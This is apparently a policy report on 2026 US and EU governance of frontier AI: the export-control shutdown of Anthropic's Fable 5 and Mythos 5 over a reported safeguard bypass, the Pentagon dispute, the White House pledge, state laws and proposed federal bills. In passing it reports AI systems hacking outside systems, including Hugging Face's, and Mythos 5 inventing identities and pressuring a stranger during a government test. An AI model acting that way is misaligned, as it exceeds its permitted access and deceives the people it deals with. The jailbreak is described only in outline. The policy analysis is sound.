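Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong classifiers. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cyber-security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding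 a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets the model to help with a wide range of dangerous tasks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. With the right prompt, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

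Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, and by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

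Daily talks followed. On 26 June Commerce let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### How export law reached a model on a server

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can require a single company to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The June order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model,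 according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The order also applied inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office would need a licence to use the model unless they were a permanent resident.

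The limit on foreign access became a general shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell, in real time, which users inside the United States were foreign nationals, though it might have been able to block users abroad by their IP addresses. Businesses had also built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which foreign staff could use without dealing with Anthropic directly. Anthropic faced penalties for violations and had no time to build nationality checks, so the only safe way to comply was to turn the models off for everyone.

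### Questions no court answered

The order's legality depends mainly on what, if anything, Anthropic exports when someone abroad uses its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities. The clearest export would be a model's weights, but these stay on the server when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and none of its ordinary customers. The model's answers might also count as exports if they contained information needed for a cyber-weapon. The order seems to depend on the broadest possibility, that any foreign use of the model is an export.

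Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading a considerable stretch. Under the bureau's rules, a deemed export has to release the technology itself, and someone who gets an answer from Fable never sees its weights or code. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

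Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, where a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. But the rules don't treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. It also cited a power over emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and notice procedure for using that power. According to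 The Next Web (2026), an American legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the law protects a model's outputs as informational material.

Commerce lifted the order a week after that lawsuit, and no court appears to have ruled on any of these questions. Anthropic, which had the most reason to sue, obeyed the order and negotiated instead. Commerce could send another such letter to any American developer, and nobody knows whether a court would uphold it.

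### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

Officials criticised Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the way the company responded to concerns about Fable. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a last resort. His account has some support from Anthropic itself, which had said that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

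Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the bypass got no further than that margin.

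The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw Fable because it thought the finding was trivial, and officials may have seen that refusal as reckless. Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements whether officials had asked it to withdraw the model before sending the letter. The members of Congress asked Lutnick about this, and the answer would largely settle who behaved badly.

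Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It has an interest in playing down the flaw, but it named the models it tested, and both Amazon and the government could check its claim against the original report. Commerce doesn't seem to have published any evidence of its own. The flaw also seems to have been narrow, because Fable came back with a new classifier aimed at the one technique. If officials had believed that a prompt could turn Fable into a cyber-weapon, they would probably have asked for more than a classifier.

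### What Anthropic gave in return

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary programming.

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In its own list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside compute for government testing and research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

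Anthropic was already doing some of what it committed to. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic says the commitments partly reflect nearly two years of earlier work. The list includes no penalty for breaking a commitment, so the main pressure on Anthropic to comply is the possibility of another letter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no American statute requires a developer to get approval for a release.

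### Who decided

Commerce formally made the decision, but according to Transformer it was really the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

CAISI had little influence on the decision, although it seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. It was more useful during the repair, when Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials, and CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards.

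Anthropic says those researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI published no assessment, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this. If it is true, the government forced a model offline because of a private company's report, even though the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards.

Relying on tips like this is risky because the company reporting a flaw may stand to gain from a ban. Amazon had little to gain, since it invests in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity, but the next company to call the treasury secretary might compete directly with the developer it reports.

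### The delay to GPT-5.6

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released the model to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned.

OpenAI had an easier experience. It hadn't launched the model, so no customer lost a tool they relied on, and there is no public sign that it received an export-control letter. It had also just seen what could happen to a developer that refused an official request.

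The GPT-5.6 delay may be a better guide than the Fable order to how the government will use this power, because a credible threat often makes a formal order unnecessary. Informal pressure is also harder to examine. The letter to Anthropic leaked, so lawyers and members of Congress could criticize its reasoning. No comparable document about OpenAI's delay is public, so outsiders can't tell what the government feared or what OpenAI changed to satisfy it.

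### Power and competence

The Fable order shows that governments can exert power over developers. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet it switched the model off within hours and changed it before restoring it. No published finding by AISI or CAISI has had a comparable effect.

However, only Washington could have done this, because Anthropic is an American company. Allied governments had no say when the order cut off their defenders' access to Mythos 5. The order also had no effect on Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Anthropic says could write the same exploit code. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is right about open-weight models, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, those servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic's shutdown showed that controls work there.

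Using this power for long would also harm the government's own interests. Rozenshtein points out that a prolonged ban could have weakened confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly.

A government's power to coerce developers does not make it good at overseeing them. A competent order would have described the risk, explained why Fable was more dangerous than the models left on sale, and specified what would count as a fix. Six days after the letter, members of Congress were still asking Lutnick for all of this information.

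The order was also poorly targeted. The reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who were meant to have a version with fewer safeguards. It barred Anthropic's foreign staff as well, and Rozenshtein notes that such a bar could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Officials could reasonably have paused access to Fable for a few days while CAISI checked whether other models could do the same thing. If a credible source says that a new model can help people mount serious cyber-attacks, officials may not have weeks to investigate, and a brief recall could do far less harm than the attacks. But that doesn't justify restricting one model for 18 days if other models could give the same help, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

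### The Pentagon's blacklist

The June order also looked suspicious because of what the same government had done to Anthropic in February. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the history. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models for some time and had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it didn't think Claude was safe for either.

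On 24 February, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

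Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

In the government's defence, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But the Pentagon could have done so by cancelling its contract with Anthropic. Barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing to protect military decisions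 from a private veto, and it showed other developers that they might be penalised for disagreeing.

Anthropic had brought a separate case in Washington because the Pentagon had also designated it a supply chain risk under a different procurement law. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had deployed it. Both could be right, since Anthropic could still train the next model differently, but Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

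The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

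The government used its power to try to remove a developer's restrictions in the Pentagon dispute, but in June it demanded stronger ones. Whether government authority over developers makes AI safer depends on what the people who hold it want.

The evidence that the June order was also retaliation is much weaker. Hegseth celebrated the order publicly, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But Amazon's finding was real, OpenAI faced a delay too, and senior officials pushed to restore Anthropic's access within weeks. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so Anthropic and its customers could not rule out a grudge at the time.

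## The White House pledge and the laws proposed in its place

By September 2026 the Trump administration had shown that it could force a frontier model offline, but it had no standing rules for when it would do so. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed a one-page pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump called "morally binding". Over the next ten weeks, members of Congress proposed legally binding rules.

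### Four layers of self-policing

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the pledge, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber-security and biology, and for hacking into systems they weren't meant to touch. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports.

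Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both the British and American offices, did not sign.

Each company chooses its own auditor, since the text commits it only to "partner with" one. The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than judging whether the model is safe. A company whose monitoring reliably detected a dangerous ability could release the model anyway and still pass the audit, although it would be breaking its promise to fix problems. The reports go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers, as the Free Press Journal quotes them, requires the company to publish anything.

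A company that breaks the pledge faces no set penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is a fair description of the problem, but it is also a reason to fund outsiders with the skills to examine them.

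The internal team may be the weakest layer. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI evidently had people who could see the danger. The pledge asks companies to "empower" such people but doesn't let them veto a launch.

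The signatories and their allies disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei and Zuckerberg described the pledge as a start. The pledge refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the pledge "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

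The pledge probably matters more for Meta than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already let two governments test their models. Meta has announced no such agreement with either government, so even an outside auditor that it picks and pays would add some scrutiny.

### A deadline without a law behind it

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that Trump set up in the autumn, has since set 31 December as the pledge's deadline for frontier developers to hire their external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

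Congress hasn't given the Force any powers, so it can't fine a developer that misses the date. But it speaks for an administration that took Anthropic's models offline in June with an export-control letter, and few developers will want to risk a similar action. That pressure should work well for getting developers to hire auditors, because anyone can check whether a company has signed a contract. It is much less useful for making the audits strict. A developer could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it a narrow brief, and the Force would need its own technical staff to notice.

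### What existing law already allows

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can investigate developers without a new statute. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry had begun that summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

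The law behind the inquiry bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It contains no standard for AI safety, so the FTC can't punish a company merely for selling a risky model. But if a developer tells customers its safeguards work while its own tests show they don't, the FTC can argue that the developer deceived them. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a fine, but a company that later breaks the order faces fines.

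This lets the FTC demand internal documents from an unwilling developer, which neither AISI nor the American testing office can do. But its expertise is in consumer law, and it would need help to judge the quality of a cyber test. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, which few developers have said about a government test.

The FTC might give the pledge some legal force, because a company that publicly promises to hire an independent auditor and then doesn't could count as deceiving its customers. The administration doesn't seem to have planned this. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the FTC.

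Private lawsuits are another possibility. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer-crime law over the incident in which its AI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive, but claimants can sue only after something has gone wrong, and a court may take years to decide who was at fault.

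### What the states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House pledge. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about nine times that amount. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

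A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

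Most importantly, a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. The company still writes the framework, but once it publishes a promise, the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it.

New York's amended RAISE Act requires much the same of developers with revenue above $500 million. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

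The fines are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI takes in about $109 million a day, so its revenue matches California's maximum fine in roughly 13 minutes. A company that gained even a day's lead by breaking its framework would benefit, unless the lawsuit also drove away customers or investors.

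The definition of an incident leaves out some near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, except when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California's law probably wouldn't have required a report when Mythos 5 invented identities during AISI's test in July and pressured a stranger to accept its code, because nobody was hurt and the person it deceived didn't work for Anthropic.

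None of this lets a state official stop a release, though states have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. The requirements that survived are closer to what the leading companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

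Even so, these are the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers, and other governments are watching how they work. Ziosi (2026) argues in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will matter for AI governance worldwide.

### From one draft to several bills

In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would make developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by private organisations that CAISI licenses. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it would also give CAISI the statutory basis it lacks.

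The draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. DLA Piper thought it could override all three frontier laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called the override a "non-starter". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it worse than nothing.

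On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its main provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any issue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Charging by the day is a real improvement on the state laws, but it still comes to less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue. The bill would also let the government suspend a dangerous model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, and would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. It went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

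Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the new version. Two stronger proposals have followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift.

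The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company's own staff use them and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

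Two other drafts show what opponents of such powers may accept. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would let the government block models and would also override state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

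| Proposal | Access | Power over release | Auditors and who pays | Effect on state law | Progress by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | Published frameworks and safety reports, accident reports | – | Private, with a CAISI licence | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Incident reports and reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Can suspend development or deployment | Private, with a federal licence | Overrides new laws on the same subjects | In House committee |
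| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations under a Commerce regulator | Can block dangerous models | Private | Leaves stronger laws alone | Released by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a Commerce regulator | Approval needed before release | Private | Leaves stronger laws alone | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, before internal use and release | Commerce secretary can block | Government staff, so public money | Leaves stronger laws alone | Discussion draft |
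| Senate negotiators' draft | – | Can block unsafe models | – | Overrides state AI laws | Draft, September |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Can block only above the threshold | Private and registered, and developers may pay them | Overrides some laws | Shown to lawmakers |

Anthropic says its draft contains "sensible policies" that it has advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. That seems right, because the Commerce Department can currently block one with just a letter. The draft's figures resemble those California's law uses to decide what a company must disclose, but the draft would use them to decide when the government may act. The word "imminent" could cause particular trouble, since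 a developer can argue that no attack is imminent before its model is released.

Funding gets far less attention than powers, and a power to block releases is only as good as the people who run it. Suppose that the SAFE AI Act placed ten evaluators at each of five developers, at IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year each:

5 × 10 × $350,000 = $17.5 million a year

That is more than the testing office's whole 2026 budget, before the cost of computing power and staff to run the scheme. It is about four hours of OpenAI's revenue, so Congress could easily recover it through a fee on developers.

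### Releasing a model despite a warning

Suppose again that, a week before launch, a tester gets a new model to help with a pathogen. This time the tester is an outside evaluator, and the chief executive wants to launch with only a partial fix.

If the White House pledge is the only rule, the evaluator's finding goes to the company's internal team and to the committee of directors. The directors could stop the launch if the company has given them that power. If they don't stop it, the model is released on schedule. The government may know about the problem if its own testers also had access to the model, but the pledge doesn't require the company or the evaluator to tell it. The evaluator's contract with the developer may forbid it from warning the public.

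In California, the developer also has to publish a report by launch day with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The public may therefore learn that something is wrong, though in the developer's own words and with sensitive details removed. The finding isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed. If the company's framework promised not to release such a model, the attorney general can sue only after the company breaks that promise. The company can also rewrite the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A worried employee can go to the attorney general before the launch, with legal protection, but nobody in the state government can order the company to wait.

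Under the MONITOR Act, the developer couldn't launch without approval. A private verification organisation would test the model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could refuse approval until the developer had fixed the problem. Even a slow or hesitant regulator would therefore hold up the dangerous model, along with plenty of harmless ones. Under the pledge and the California law, by contrast, a developer can release a model unless someone intervenes.

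The regulator could still fail. It might never hear of the flaw if the verifier missed it or played it down. The commerce secretary answers to the president, who might want the model released before a Chinese rival. Because the approval covers only release, the developer's staff might keep using the model while they waited. The SAFE AI Act deals with internal use directly.

Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach official, and the delay to GPT-5.6 supports their view. But a developer under a licensing law, unlike one today, would know in advance what it had to show and could go to court if the regulator refused without good reason.

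### Private auditors or public examiners

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, Anthropic's draft and the pledge all rely on private auditors. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should create "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Private firms can also pay more and hire faster than governments.

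The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that there are only about five frontier labs, and that building a new private industry to assess them may be slower and less independent than having the government do it.

The small number of developers also undermines the idea of a competitive market for verifiers. A verifier with thousands of clients can survive losing one by being strict, but if the whole market has five clients, losing one might close the firm. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators' pay must not depend on the results, but this doesn't protect them much if the developer can hire somebody else next year. A better rule would have the regulator assign auditors to developers and collect the fees itself, so that auditors would compete to please the regulator.

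Jacobs prefers public examiners for a simpler reason, that "no industry gets to police itself". Government staff can also use classified knowledge of weapons, which few private auditors could see. But relying on them carries political risk. The American testing office has no permanent leader and publishes almost nothing about American models. An evaluator inside OpenAI who reports to such an office could find a serious flaw that never becomes public. A private auditor with a legal duty to publish might be more independent.

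Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes using both. Companies would test their own models, qualified outsiders would check them, and the government would have to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft has some interest in this arrangement, because mandatory testing at what it calls the "true frontier" would fall mainly on its rivals, although it also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. This is still the most sensible way to divide the work. Private firms are good at ordinary auditing, such as checking that a company's monitoring is switched on and that its staff follow procedure. People who have security clearances and can't lose a client over their findings should judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

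### Speed and binding duties

Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier AI, according to Duball, and Huang says that there is "no conflict" between innovation and safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that AI's progress has "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. Supporters of voluntary rules can also point out that the Super Intelligence Force's deadline comes three months after the pledge, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after becoming law, by which time frontier models would have changed a great deal.

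Schiff, Jacobs and a coalition that includes Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen want binding duties. In its letter to the Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the coalition welcomes the companies' voluntary transparency but says it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asks for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Alex Pascal, now at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

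Johnson's argument is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but it does little to justify having no statute at all. Congress can require a regulator to set standards and let it revise them as models change. The SAFE AI Act does this, and it would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, which answers part of the complaint about delay.

Flexibility has also had drawbacks for the companies. The June order gave Anthropic no reasons and almost no time to comply. Even a developer that dislikes regulation may prefer a regulator with published standards to orders like that one. This may be why Microsoft wants testing "under the rule of law" and why Anthropic wrote a bill.

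Congress has been slow so far. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found senators equally doubtful about three bills of their own, including Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again in the next one. Democrats take control that month, which should help. But Trump could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three strongest proposals.

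## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has most of the powers that Congress is debating. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models, have a model taken off the European market and fine the company. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

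### Which models pose systemic risk

A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. The Act puts extra duties on providers (its word for developers) whose models pose "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk, specific to the most capable models, of harm that can spread widely through the products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI as examples.

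The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can qualify. It may have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt that decision.

Training compute is easier to measure than capability, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is ten times as high. GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times the EU threshold, while Apertus, the Swiss public model, used less than two-thirds of it.

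A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Office should therefore learn about some models before they are finished, while no British law guarantees AISI such early notice. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must base the argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

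The Commission can change the threshold, and it will probably need to. As compute gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed it. Better training methods may also produce a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, and the Office would then have to find that model on its own.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

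- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack.

The provider does all this testing itself. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

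The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the changes don't suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission labels amended passages in its online text of the Act, and it labels none in Article 51 or the four enforcement articles described below.

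### The Code of Practice

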